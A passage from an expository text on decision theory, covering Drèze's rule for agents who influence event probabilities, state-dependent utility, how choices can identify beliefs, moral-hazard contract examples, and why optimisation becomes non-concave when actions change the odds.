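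αV(v) + (1 − α)V(w) ≥ V(αv + (1 − α)w),

which is the definition of a convex function.

Next, let the second bet be the constant bet that pays the worst prize whatever happens. Its list is all zeros and its value is 0. Timing doesn't matter when one of the bets is constant, so the two sides are now equal:

αV(v) = V(αv).

Scaling all the utilities by α therefore scales the value by α, a property called positive homogeneity.

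By a theorem in convex analysis, a continuous function with both properties is the *support function* of exactly one closed convex set. For each direction v, the support function gives the maximum of p · v over the points p in the set, which measures how far the set extends in that direction. The product p · v is the sum of p(e) times v(e), so it is the expected utility of the bet under p. This gives Drèze's formula once we show that each point p is a probability distribution. The values p(e) add up to 1 because a bet that pays the best prize in every event is worth exactly 1, and the timing doesn't matter when that bet is mixed with another. None of the values is negative because a bet that pays the best prize in all events but one can't be worth more than 1.

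We can also recover the set of attainable distributions from the values of bets. Each bet limits p, because no attainable distribution can give the bet an expected utility above its value. A bet that pays $100 if the archer wins is worth 50, so 100p can't exceed 50 and p is at most 0.5. A bet that pays $100 if the archer loses is worth 100, which allows p to be as low as 0. With two events, these two bets are enough to find the whole range of p. With more events, the set can have a more complicated shape, and finding it takes more bets.

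The theorem makes P unique if the utility of a prize doesn't vary with the event. Drèze and Rustichini later proved a version in which utility can vary.

### What a preference for early news reveals

Drèze takes a preference for tossing first as a sign that the agent has influence. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, prove a more general result about such preferences. Economists had often treated people's wish to hear news early, when they can't act on it, as a taste in its own right. In Ergin and Sarver's example, someone may get a promotion and a large rise in several years. If she could borrow against the rise, she would benefit from knowing now. If she can neither save nor borrow but still wants to know early, she may be doing something the economist can't see, such as choosing a car or furniture to suit her future income,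 or preparing herself mentally.

Ergin and Sarver show that, given their other axioms, any agent who prefers early news behaves *as if* she takes a hidden action after the early news and before the rest of the uncertainty resolves. The value of a prospect is the average, over the possible early news, of the best she can do after hearing it, net of the action's cost. Drèze's formula has a similar structure, but his actions have no cost and affect only the probabilities of events. In Ergin and Sarver's model, actions can also affect the agent's tastes or give her information.

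One of their applications is school choice. A student will get school A however she ranks the schools, unless another student also wants it, in which case she gets whichever of A and B she ranks higher. Suppose she thinks each school is equally likely to be the better one for her, the better one is worth 1 and the other 0, and doing the research to find out which is better lowers her payoff by 0.2. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that her ranking matters. If she learns first whether it matters, she does the research only when it's useful, and expects 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. If she has to submit her ranking without knowing, her best option is to research anyway, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.55.

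So an archer who asks for the coin toss to come first probably has something to adjust, but it needn't be his aim. He might want to decide how carefully to study the wind, or whether to book a holiday. Drèze concludes that the archer can influence the result, but this follows only if we assume that his hidden actions affect only the events.

### Optimism and pessimism about the same odds

The attainable set also appears in a theory of people who can't influence events and don't know the odds. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the *maxmin expected utility* model, in which an agent considers a set of probability distributions and values each bet at its lowest expected utility. They wanted to explain, among other things, why many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. Baccelli points out that Drèze's rule mirrors theirs, taking the maximum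 over the set instead of the minimum.

Compare the archer with a cautious spectator, who knows only that the archer's probability of winning is somewhere between 0 and 0.5.

| $100 prize | Archer | Cautious spectator |
|---|---|---|
| On winning | 50 | 0 |
| On losing | 100 | 50 |
| On whichever event a coin picks after the shot | 50 | 50 |

Averaging the first two rows gives 75 for the archer and 25 for the spectator. The late toss is therefore worse than the average for the archer but better for the spectator, because it replaces the spectator's unknown odds with known ones. Ergin and Sarver noticed a related symmetry in an earlier version of their paper, *A Subjective Model of Temporal Preferences*, in which maxmin preferences overlap with a class of hidden-action preferences for *late* news.

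Baccelli uses the symmetry to derive the rule without coins or roulette wheels. He objects to Drèze's use of them partly because they introduce events that the agent by definition can't influence. Savage's framework contains only events, prizes and preferences among bets. Shiri Alon and Schmeidler had already derived the maxmin rule within that framework in 2014. Their axiom was roughly that averaging the utilities of two bets event by event never produces a bet worse than both. Baccelli reverses this axiom, so that averaging never produces a bet better than both. In one of his examples, a manager who controls a promotion values two bets at 45 each but their average at only 30, because each original bet rewards a different decision and the average hardly rewards either.

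The rest of the derivation follows from Alon and Schmeidler's existing theorem. If someone's preferences satisfy the new axiom, the reversed preferences satisfy the old one, so the theorem applies to them. Changing the sign of the utilities then turns the minimum back into a maximum.

Bets alone therefore can't always show whether someone has influence. A second spectator could also be unable to affect the shot but always assume the most favourable odds for whatever he has backed. Like the archer, he would value a $100 payout on a win at $50 and a $100 payout on a loss at $100. To tell them apart, an observer would have to watch what they do or count how often each wins their bets.

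### Why the sure-thing principle fails

The symmetry suggests that the rule will violate the *sure-thing principle*, one of Savage's axioms, since Gilboa and Schmeidler designed their rule to accommodate such violations. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same whenever some event fails to occur, the choice between them shouldn't depend on what that common payment is.

In Baccelli's example, the manager decides whether to promote her own employee. Elsewhere, a manager she does not know is deciding on another promotion. She cannot influence that decision and gives the promotion a probability of one half. She is considering four bets, with the dollar payments below. The last column gives her expected payment when she makes the better decision about her own employee.

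| Bet | Both promoted | Only the other employee | Only her employee | Neither | Best expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 45 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| D | 0 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 75 |

With bet A she should promote her employee, which gives her $50 or $40 with equal probability. With bets B, C and D she shouldn't. She therefore prefers A to B and D to C. But A and B pay the same as each other if the other employee isn't promoted, and so do C and D. If the other employee is promoted, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. The sure-thing principle therefore requires her to prefer C to D if she prefers A to B.

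She breaks the principle because she has to make the same decision about her employee in both cases. The $100 in the "neither" column makes it worth refusing the promotion, but then she can't collect the $50 that bet C offers if both employees succeed. So a payment in one event changes what she does, which affects what she gets in another.

She would no longer break the principle if she could find out whether the other employee was promoted before deciding on her own employee's promotion. She could then get $50 from any of the bets if the other employee was promoted, and otherwise $40 from A or B and $100 from C or D. A and B would therefore both be worth $45, and C and D would both be worth $75.

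The example also works without full control. If the manager can only move the probability of a promotion between 1/4 and 3/4, as with her colleague's employee, and her utility is linear in money, the four values become 37.5, 35, 45 and 57.5, and the order within each pair is the same as before.

### What survives of Savage's axioms

The rule does satisfy Savage's requirement that the size of a prize shouldn't affect which event a person would rather bet on. An agent who bets on an event will always push its probability as high as possible, whether the prize is $100 or $100,000, so we can rank events by their highest attainable probability. For the manager, this is 1 for her own employee's promotion, 3/4 for her colleague's employee's and 1/2 for the stranger's. Baccelli notes that satisfying the requirement may seem odd, because people often describe moral hazard as a case in which probabilities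 depend on prizes. The original archer breaks the requirement only because he also cares about winning, and a small prize isn't enough to make him give that up.

These highest attainable probabilities don't form a probability distribution. The highest is 3/4 both for her colleague's employee getting the promotion and for his not getting it, so the two sum to 1.5. The excess of 0.5 is the width of the range within which she can move the probability that he gets it, from 1/4 to 3/4.

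Dominance also holds for choosing between bets. If one bet pays at least as much as another in every event, it is worth at least as much, because the agent can act just as she would have with the other bet. The athlete went wrong by applying dominance to training and resting, which are actions that change the odds. But a bet that pays more in some event may be worth no more overall, even if the agent could make that event happen. For the manager, a bet that pays $100 if she doesn't promote her employee and $50 if she does is worth no more than a bet that pays $100 if she doesn't and nothing if she does, because she will refuse the promotion and take the $100 in either case.

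### Can Savage's framework include influence?

Joyce and Wakker hold that Savage's framework requires events beyond the agent's influence, so the failure of one of his main axioms here would not surprise them. Baccelli replies by distinguishing the framework from the theory that Savage built in it. The framework consists of events, prizes, bets and an agent's preferences among the bets. The theory adds axioms that lead to a single probability distribution. An agent with influence can break the axioms, but her bets still fit the framework, and a precise rule describes them. Baccelli's derivation uses techniques that Wakker helped to develop, although Wakker's textbook rules out using them directly in such cases.

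Baccelli claims this only for an observer who wants to describe someone's bets. He acknowledges that Joyce and Wakker are mainly concerned with which decisions are rational, and on that question their objection is much stronger. A manager who prefers A to B and then follows the sure-thing principle will choose C over D, which costs her an expected $25. Savage's framework also leaves out her actions, so it can represent that she values bet D at 75, but not that she has to refuse the promotion to get that much.

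### Where Drèze's rule stops applying

Drèze excludes cases in which the agent cares about the action itself, as when effort reduces her utility. The axiom about constant bets fails in those cases, because someone whose prize is the same whatever happens would rather make no effort. Baccelli shows that the size of the prize can then matter. Suppose that the manager's utility is linear in money, and that making her employee's promotion certain reduces it by 20, with proportionally smaller reductions for lower probabilities. She would rather have $100 on her own employee's promotion than on the stranger's, since the first bet is worth 80 to her and the second 50. But if each bet instead pays $50 if the promotion happens and $40 if it doesn't, the extra $10 isn't worth the effort, so the bet on her own employee is worth 40 and the bet on the stranger is worth 45. An agent who was merely optimistic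 about unknown odds wouldn't change her preference like this, so the disutility of effort can sometimes help an observer distinguish influence from optimism.

The rule also assumes that the attainable set is the same for every bet. Drèze mentions a nervous archer whose shots become less accurate as the stakes rise. If he can win half the time for $100 but only 30% of the time for $100,000, the larger prize is worth $30,000 to him instead of $50,000. Early information can hurt him too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether winning earns him $100,000 or nothing, and not knowing the result keeps him calm enough to win 45% of the time. If the coin is tossed after he shoots, the bet is worth 0.5 × 0.45 × $100,000 = $22,500. If it is tossed before, the bet is worth only 0.5 × 0.3 × $100,000 = $15,000, because he can't shoot as though he hadn't heard the result.

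Drèze also excludes contests against opponents who choose their own strategies, because a player may reasonably want the toss to come later if an opponent could respond to the result.

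## Whether choices reveal beliefs and values separately

Drèze's basic theorem lets an observer work out from an archer's bets which probabilities he can reach. It assumes that a prize is worth the same to him whether he wins or loses, which is often false. Suppose an athlete who cannot influence tomorrow's match is indifferent between $100 if she wins and $100 if she loses. An observer who makes the same assumption about her would conclude that she gives herself an even chance. But she might plan to spend the money on a party after a win and leave it in the bank after a loss, so that each dollar is worth twice as much to her if she wins. She must then think her chance of winning is only one in three, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

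The athlete's utility is *state-dependent*, meaning that the utility of a prize varies with the event in which she receives it. For her, a win multiplies the utility of money. An archer who values winning for its own sake also has state-dependent utility, but for him a win adds a fixed amount to the utility of every prize.

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a man paralysed by a neurological disease, who may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must put his chance of recovery at 90%, because the policy then loses her $10,000 nine times as often as it gains her $90,000. But she would value money more if she could spend it with him. If money would be worth twice as much to her if he recovered, her indifference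 means she puts his chance at 9/11, or about 82%.

### Why bets fix only the products

With state-dependent utility, a bet f is worth

V(f) = Σₑ p(e) · uₑ(f(e)),

where uₑ(f(e)) is the utility of the prize f(e) in event e. If we multiply all the utilities in an event by a constant and divide its probability by the same constant, the product stays the same. So does the value of every bet, and therefore every choice between bets. Suppose that p gives every event a positive probability, and let q be any other distribution that does so too. Then q fits the agent's choices exactly as well as p does, as long as we replace each utility function uₑ with

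uₑ*(x) = [p(e) / q(e)] · uₑ(x).

In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) illustrates this with a currency example adapted from Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane. Suppose a pound will be worth $1 if some event happens and $2 if it doesn't. If someone is indifferent between winning $100 if the event happens and winning $100 if it doesn't, they seem to give it a probability of 1/2. But if an observer offers them bets in pounds, they will want twice as many pounds for betting on the event as for betting against it, so the observer will infer a probability of 1/3. To choose between 1/2 and 1/3, the observer would need to know which currency has the same value to this person whether or not the event happens.

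Savage's theory gets a unique probability distribution by assuming that utility doesn't depend on the state. His axioms don't justify this assumption. They require the agent to rank prizes in the same order in every event and to have the same attitude to risk in each. The athlete meets both requirements. She always prefers more money to less, and doubling all her utilities after a win doesn't change how she ranks gambles that pay out after a win. Tsakas contrasts her with a wife who would enjoy taking risks with money only if her husband were well. Unlike the athlete's choices, the wife's would show that no single utility function fits both events.

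The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem with Savage in a letter. Savage replied that it was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

An observer can predict which bets someone will choose from the products of their probabilities and utilities, without knowing either separately. Separating them matters when someone wants to use the probabilities or the utilities alone. For example, in a 2018 paper in the journal *Risks*, Drèze mentions the common view that medical decisions should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities.

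### How influence can break the tie

Drèze and Karni both argue that the problem can be solved if the agent is able to influence the events. The simplest case has two events and two actions. Suppose the athlete now has some influence, and wins with probability 0.6 if she tries hard and 0.3 if she takes it easy. Consider trying hard on its own. An observer can multiply the probability of winning by x and the probability of losing by y, and divide the utilities by the same numbers, provided that the new probabilities still add up to 1:

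0.6x + 0.4y = 1.

This equation has infinitely many solutions. For example, x = 0.5 and y = 1.75 turn (0.6, 0.4) into (0.3, 0.7). But if the value of a prize doesn't depend on how hard she tried, the same x and y must also work when she takes it easy:

0.3x + 0.7y = 1.

With x = 0.5 and y = 1.75, the left-hand side is 1.375 instead of 1, so these numbers no longer give a probability distribution. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.3x − 0.3y = 0, so x and y are equal. Both must then be 1, which means that only the original probabilities fit both actions.

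An observer can work out a person's probabilities and the relative value of money to her after a win or a loss from her choices between bets, even without seeing how hard she tries. Suppose she has a 0.6 chance of winning if she tries hard and a 0.3 chance if she doesn't, and she doesn't mind effort. A dollar is worth 2 to her after a win and 1 after a loss, and a bet pays w dollars for winning and l for losing. If 2w is greater than l, she tries hard and the bet is worth 1.2w + 0.4l, so she would give up $3 of the losing prize for another $1 of the winning prize. If 2w is less than l, she takes it easy and the bet is worth 0.6w + 0.7l, so she would give up only about 86 cents. With $100 for losing, this rate of exchange jumps when the prize for winning passes $50. She has no reason to prefer either result at that point, so the observer can infer that a dollar is worth twice as much to her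 after a win, and then use the two rates to calculate the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3.

The method still works if she also values winning for its own sake. If a win adds 20 to her utility, she starts trying when the prize for winning passes $40 if losing pays $100, and $90 if losing pays $200. Each extra $100 for losing still raises the threshold by $50, which shows that money is worth twice as much to her after a win. We can then calculate the 20 from the position of the threshold.

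With n events, we can write the probabilities that each action gives them as a row of a matrix P. A rescaling is a column of n positive numbers x, and it must satisfy

Px = 1,

where 1 stands for a column of ones. Setting every entry of x to 1 always works. It is the only solution if P has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent, so that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Baccelli proves a version of this *full-rank condition* and traces the main idea to Drèze's 1961 article.

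The condition identifies the probabilities only if the value of a prize doesn't depend on the action. Otherwise an observer could keep x = 0.5 and y = 1.75, divide the second pair of probabilities by 1.375 to get about 0.11 and 0.89, and multiply all her utilities by 1.375 whenever she takes it easy. This would again leave the value of every bet unchanged. Baccelli points out that earlier writers relied on an unstated assumption of this kind, and that their solutions fail without it. *Expected Utility in 3D* treats dependence on the act as another source of rival representations, alongside state-dependence and the choice of utility scale. Such dependence is plausible, since a prize might well feel better to someone who has worked for it.

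### A player who influences every event

Drèze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, concluded that choices identify the attainable set uniquely when it is full-dimensional and only partly when it isn't. A set is full-dimensional if it contains as many linearly independent distributions as there are events. In the version published in 2004, they said that full-dimensionality means the agent believes she can influence the probability of every state. Baccelli shows that this is wrong, because an agent can influence every event without the set being full-dimensional.

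His counterexample has three events, two of which are always equally likely. A chess player facing an equally strong opponent could be in this position if he can choose between a quiet opening, which often leads to a draw, and a sharp one, which usually doesn't. An observer could describe the player in two ways.

| | Win | Draw | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet opening, first description | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
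| Sharp opening, first description | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Quiet opening, second description | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Sharp opening, second description | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The second description halves the probability of winning and multiplies the probability of losing by 1.5. It also doubles the utility of money after a win and multiplies it by 2/3 after a loss. Each product of probability and utility stays the same, so the player would choose the same bets under both descriptions. He thinks he wins as often as he loses in the first description, but loses three times as often as he wins in the second. Compared with the first description, the second also triples the value of money to him after a win relative to its value after a loss.

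The player's choice of opening changes the probability of all three results, but the observer needs an action that changes the ratio of wins to losses. Adding an opening of intermediate sharpness wouldn't help, because it would also make wins and losses equally likely. If studying the opponent's games gave the player probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the second description would turn these into 0.25, 0.2 and 0.45. Those add up to only 0.9, so the observer could rule out that description.

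This counterexample shows that the full-rank condition is more demanding than Drèze and Rustichini suggested, though it does not refute the condition. An agent needs n sufficiently different ways to influence n events, and most people don't have that much influence over the things they bet on.

### Beliefs about the world and about oneself

Suppose that the athlete's bets do reveal the probabilities 0.6 and 0.3. Baccelli argues that the bets still don't reveal her beliefs about the world. Each number is her belief about the match *given* one way of playing it, so it combines her opinions of her opponent and herself. She may have arrived at 0.6 because she thinks her opponent is weak, or because she thinks her opponent is strong and that she plays superbly when she tries. Someone using her judgement to bet on the opponent's next match would need to know which.

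For some events, the two kinds of belief can't be separated even in principle. When a manager decides on her own employee's promotion, her belief about whether it will happen is a belief about what she will do. When she can only make recommendations to a colleague, she may have a view of the employee's prospects apart from her own influence, but nobody has a principled way of extracting it from the range of probabilities she can bring about. Baccelli concludes that using influence to identify beliefs replaces one identification problem with another. In 1961, Drèze had accepted a strange consequence of his approach, that we can define an event's subjective probability precisely only if the decision-maker chooses that probability.

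The objection is strong if the aim is to measure someone's beliefs so that other people can use them, but much weaker if the aim is to help her choose an action. To decide how to play, the athlete needs p(o|a), her chance of winning given each way of playing. How much of that chance comes from her opponent's weakness doesn't affect the decision.

### Karni's theory with visible actions and news

Drèze's observer sees only the agent's bets, but in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs* (Karni 2007) the observer also sees her actions. The agent chooses an action and a bet together, as when someone diets to reduce the risk of a heart attack and also buys health insurance. Karni can therefore allow for actions that are unpleasant in themselves, which Drèze's original theory excludes.

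Observing the actions is not enough to identify the probabilities. In Karni's theory, each action has its own function that converts a bet's expected utility into the combined value of the action and the bet. That function can include the factor of 1.375 that made the wrong probabilities fit the athlete's choices. So Karni adds *new information*, and assumes that the agent updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule and that her utilities stay the same.

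Suppose that the athlete finds trying hard and taking it easy equally pleasant, and that she holds a bet that gives her a utility of 10 whether she wins or loses. Because the result doesn't affect her utility, she is indifferent between the two actions, and news about the likely result won't change that.

An observer who wrongly uses x = 0.5 and y = 1.75 thinks the bet is worth 20 to her after a win and about 5.7 after a loss. If he also multiplies the value of taking it easy by 1.375, he gets a value of 10 for each action, so his mistake doesn't show. Then a scout's report arrives that is twice as likely before a win as before a loss. When he updates his probabilities, the value of trying hard rises to 12.3 and that of taking it easy to 11.7. He predicts that she will now prefer to try hard, but she is still indifferent, so he can tell his probabilities were wrong.

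Karni proves that only one set of action-dependent probabilities survives such tests if the possible news is varied enough. The proof uses known likelihoods, such as the published accuracy of a blood test that screens for Down syndrome in pregnancy. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni 2008) doesn't require known likelihoods. The agent chooses a complete plan, which assigns an action and a bet to each piece of news she might receive, and her preferences among plans also reveal her probabilities for the news. The theory depends on *constant-utility bets*, whose payments exactly offset the effect of the result on her utility. For the athlete whose money is worth twice as much after a win, $50 for winning and $100 for losing is one such bet. An observer can recognise these bets because, while the agent holds one, news about the result doesn't change how she compares actions.

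The 2008 theory still assumes that, given a result, neither what the decision-maker did nor what she learned affects how strongly she prefers one sum of money to another. In *Bayesian decision theory with action-dependent probabilities and risk attitudes*, Karni (2013) lets actions affect her attitude to risk. This matters when an action costs money, because she may take fewer risks when she has less of it.

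News can solve the chess player's problem, because a report that is more common before wins than before losses changes their relative probability. Karni's theory does less to answer the objection about beliefs and agency, because the probabilities it derives for results still depend on actions. Baccelli notes that a later version, from 2011, contains a distribution that doesn't depend on actions, but this distribution covers the signals the agent receives before acting, not the events she then influences. The theory also requires an observer who can see the agent's actions, which is usually impossible in the moral hazard problems that economists study.

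### The sailor and the weather forecast

Drèze's paper in *Risks* combines actions and news in a simpler model. A sailor is about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm builds over the Atlantic. He might miss the storm, suffer minor damage in it, or lose his mast in it. He can sail alone or take a volunteer crew, who would make losing the mast less likely. He can also wait for tomorrow's forecast before deciding.

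The crew can't affect whether the storm hits. Suppose it hits with probability 0.5, and breaks the mast half the time if the sailor is alone and a fifth of the time if he has a crew. The probabilities of no storm, a storm that spares the mast, and a storm that breaks it are then (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) alone and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) with the crew. These two rows can't have rank 3, so an observer could raise the probability of no storm to 0.75, halve the other probabilities in both rows, and adjust the utilities to compensate. The new numbers would fit the sailor's choices equally well.

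Now suppose that the forecast will settle whether he meets the storm.

| | No storm | Minor damage | Broken mast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of no storm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast of a storm, sailing alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forecast of a storm, with the crew | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The weather office supplies the probability of each forecast, so an observer can't shift probability from one forecast to the other. Each row must therefore add up to 1 after any rescaling. The first row fixes the multiplier for no storm at 1, and the other two rows then fix the multipliers for minor damage and a broken mast at 1, as the athlete's two actions did for winning and losing.

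Drèze also shows how the observer can compare utilities when taking a crew has a cost of its own. Suppose that a dollar is worth twice as much to the sailor if he has a mast to replace. If a bet paid an extra $100 after minor damage and an extra $50 after a broken mast, he would then gain the same utility in either case, so the improvement is worth the same to him with or without the crew. An observer who finds two bets that differ by such an improvement can work backwards from the amounts to the ratio of two.

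The example shows that beliefs and values can be identified separately without the agent influencing every event. Drèze's earlier approach did not work for the weather, as he and Rustichini acknowledged, but here the forecast provides the variation that the sailor cannot. The paper still repeats the explanation that Baccelli criticises, which equates a full set of independent distributions with the ability to affect every state.

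The forecast only partly answers Baccelli's other objection. The sailor's belief about the storm doesn't depend on his actions, so it is about the world alone, but his chance of losing the mast still depends on the crew. Drèze also assumes that the crew doesn't change how the sailor values money after a given result. He admits that the conditions for full identification are unlikely to hold in many situations, perhaps most, and says he wanted to make clear what identification requires. Combining actions with news makes the conditions easier to meet, though. Four possible forecasts and three actions can produce up to twelve distributions, and for three events only three of them need to be linearly independent.

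### Identification without influence

Baccelli argues that choices can reveal beliefs and values separately even without influence. The athlete's bets revealed hers because they followed one set of probabilities when winning gave her more utility and another when losing did. The bets of a spectator with no influence can also follow two sets of probabilities. If he thinks her chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.6 and always assumes the worst, he uses 0.3 when he would rather she won and 0.6 when he would rather she lost. His rate of exchange between the prizes, like hers, jumps at the point where they have the same utility. With more than two events, the same full-rank condition applies.

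Changes in the probabilities from bet to bet therefore help the observer, whatever causes them. This is awkward for the standard theory, because someone who maximises expected utility with a single distribution doesn't change probabilities in this way, and under the same assumptions bets alone can't reveal that person's beliefs. The cautious spectator's beliefs aren't fully clear either, since a range from 0.3 to 0.6 may partly reflect his dislike of unknown odds.

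Tsakas offers a method that works for a single distribution. It uses bets on a *proxy*, a second fact that is related to the event but in which the agent has no separate stake. Suppose the paralysed man is in a drug trial, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. His wife cares whether he recovers, but given either outcome, she doesn't care which treatment he had. Bets on the treatment that pay out only if he recovers therefore reveal how likely she thinks it is that he had the drug, given recovery. Bets that pay out only if he stays paralysed reveal the corresponding probability given paralysis.

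Suppose that these probabilities are 2/3 and 1/4. If r is her overall probability of recovery, then

(2/3) · r + (1/4) · (1 − r) = 1/2,

because he has an even chance of getting the drug. The solution is r = 0.6. Given recovery, she thinks it 1/3 likely that he had the placebo, so the chance of placebo and recovery together is 0.2. Dividing this by the 0.5 chance of the placebo gives 0.4, which is her probability that he would recover without the drug.

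Unlike the methods that rely on influence, this one also works for facts that are settled but unknown to the agent. Tsakas compares it to the use of instrumental variables in econometrics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption with one they can defend more easily. The example still assumes that the drug has no side effects the wife would care about, and that the man doesn't know he is in a trial, since knowing could affect his recovery.

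### Contracts that rely on the wrong beliefs

Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, show that splitting the products of probability and utility incorrectly can cost an observer money when the observer is also an employer, even if only the products affect a person's choices. In their example, a producer hires an agent to advertise a concert. High demand brings in $200, moderate demand $100 and low demand $30. A narrow campaign makes all three equally likely. A wide campaign rules out low demand and makes the other two equally likely. The producer can't see which campaign the agent runs. Running the wide campaign lowers the agent's utility by 3, and running the narrow one lowers it by 1.

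The agent's utility from money is the square root of his pay, but he envies the producer, so money is worth more to him when she earns less. His utility from pay is multiplied by 1.5 when demand is moderate and by 2.5 when it is low. The producer doesn't know this, and she infers his beliefs from his bets by assuming that his utility isn't state-dependent. She therefore concludes that, under a narrow campaign, he assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to high, moderate and low demand, when he actually assigns 1/3 to each.

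She wants the wide campaign and offers $16 if demand is high or moderate and nothing if it is low. By her calculation, the wide campaign gives him √16 − 3 = 1 and the narrow one gives him 0.5 × √16 − 1 = 1, so the offer is just enough. She expects to keep $150 − $16 = $134. But his actual utilities are

wide: (1/2) × 4 + (1/2) × 1.5 × 4 − 3 = 2

narrow: (1/3) × 4 + (1/3) × 1.5 × 4 − 1 ≈ 2.33,

so he accepts the contract and runs the narrow campaign. The producer can then expect to keep only about $99. She would have done better to ask for the narrow campaign in the first place, which she could have had for a flat fee of $1, leaving her with $109. If she had known his beliefs and utilities, she could have got the wide campaign by raising the $16 to just over $23, and kept nearly $127.

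Knowing the agent's probabilities isn't always enough to predict what he will do. In a second version, the agent's envy adds 1 to his utility when demand is moderate and 2 when it is low, whatever his pay. These additions don't affect his choices between bets, so the producer infers his probabilities correctly. She offers him $36 if demand is high or moderate and expects to keep $114. But he again runs the narrow campaign, which gives him 4, compared with 3.5 for the wide one. The additions affect his choice of campaign because the campaign changes how likely he is to receive them.

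Grant and Karni rule out contracts that make the agent pay the producer. Without this restriction, the producer could force the agent to run the wide campaign, whatever his beliefs, by setting a large enough penalty for low demand. Their example is also invented, so it shows that such mistakes are possible but not how common they are.

Karni's 2007 paper adds an example in which the mistake does no harm until news arrives. The owner of one of three boats in a regatta wants his skipper to train the crew hard, but he can't watch the training. He doesn't realise that money is worth four times as much to the skipper after finishing first as after finishing second. He also assumes that the skipper shares his probabilities of finishing first, which are 2/3 after hard training and 1/4 after light training. The skipper's actual probabilities are 0.3 and about 0.07. The owner's errors about the skipper's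 beliefs and utilities cancel out, so the first contract would lead the skipper to train the crew hard.

Then one of the other boats withdraws, and the two men agree a new contract. The owner now puts the chance of winning at 0.8 after hard training and 0.43 after light training, while the skipper puts it at 0.5 and 0.16. The skipper thinks hard training mainly turned third places into first places. Third place is no longer possible, so the same incentive has less effect on him. The owner offers about $144 for first place and $137 for second, and expects to keep $758 on average. But the skipper gets a utility of 16.59 from training lightly and 16.47 from training hard, so he trains lightly, and the owner can expect to keep only about $574.

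## Why the maximisation is harder

Suppose an agent knows its probabilities and utilities and only has to find the best action. If it has two options, such as training and resting, it can calculate both expected values and compare them. But effort, aim and spending can take any value in a range, so the agent has to search. The search is easy for a large class of problems with fixed probabilities, but many of them are no longer easy when the action changes the probabilities.

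### Why fixed odds make the search easy

A function is *concave* if a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Any local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum. If there were a higher point elsewhere, the line from the local maximum to that point would slope upward. The graph can't be below this line, so points right next to the local maximum would be higher than it, which is impossible.

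Averaging with fixed weights preserves this property. Suppose a runner has to decide how much water to carry before she knows whether the day will be hot, which has a probability of 0.6. The ideal amount is 3 units on a hot day and 1 on a cool day, and her utility falls with the square of the distance from the ideal. The value of carrying a units is

V(a) = −0.6 × (a − 3)² − 0.4 × (a − 1)².

Both utilities are concave, and so is their probability-weighted average, which has a single peak at a = 2.2. If the probability of heat rises to 0.61, the peak moves to 2.22. With any number of states, if each utility curve lies on or above every line segment joining two of its points, so does the sum of the curves weighted by fixed probabilities.

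Now take a programmer deciding what fraction a of the year to spend on an app. Working on it costs him 2a in lost wages. If the app succeeds it earns 3a, because a more polished app sells better, and if it fails it earns nothing. His utility is therefore a after a success and −2a after a failure. Both are straight lines, which count as concave. With a fixed probability of success p, his expected value is a(3p − 2), also a straight line. But if the probability of success is equal to a, the expected value is

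V(a) = a × a + (1 − a) × (−2a) = 3a² − 2a.

This is 0 if he doesn't start, −1/3 if he spends a third of the year on the app and 1 if he spends the whole year. If he tried a month and asked whether a little more work would help, he would find that it made things worse and give up, even though he would have done best to work all year.

Dupačová's *Optimization under Exogenous and Endogenous Uncertainty* makes the general point for costs, which the agent minimises, so the useful property is convexity rather than concavity. If the cost is convex in the decision for every random result, the expected cost is also convex when the distribution is fixed, but it may not be when the decision changes the distribution. Dupačová shows that the problem can be rewritten with a fixed distribution by multiplying the cost of each result by its probability density and treating the product as a new cost. The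 new cost function may not be convex, however, so the minimisation may still be hard.

### The two terms in the slope

To see what goes wrong, take the formula V(a) = Σₒ p(o|a) · u(a, o) and ask how fast V changes as a increases. By the product rule,

V′(a) = Σₒ p(o|a) · u′(a, o) + Σₒ p′(o|a) · u(a, o),

where a prime means the rate of change with a. The left-hand sum is the change in utility at the current odds, and is all there is when the probabilities are fixed. The right-hand sum is the effect of the change in the odds.

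Probabilities always add up to 1, so their rates of change add up to 0. We can therefore subtract the utility of any one outcome from all the others without altering the right-hand sum, which means that it depends only on differences in utility. With two outcomes it is

p′(win|a) × [u(a, win) − u(a, lose)].

At a = 0.5, more work would lower the programmer's expected utility at a rate of 0.5 if his chance of success stayed fixed. But more work also raises that chance at a rate of 1, and success is worth 1.5 more than failure, so the slope of his expected utility is −0.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 1.

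Concavity requires the slope never to increase, so the rate of change of the slope mustn't be positive:

V″(a) = Σₒ p(o|a) · u″(a, o) + 2 Σₒ p′(o|a) · u′(a, o) + Σₒ p″(o|a) · u(a, o).

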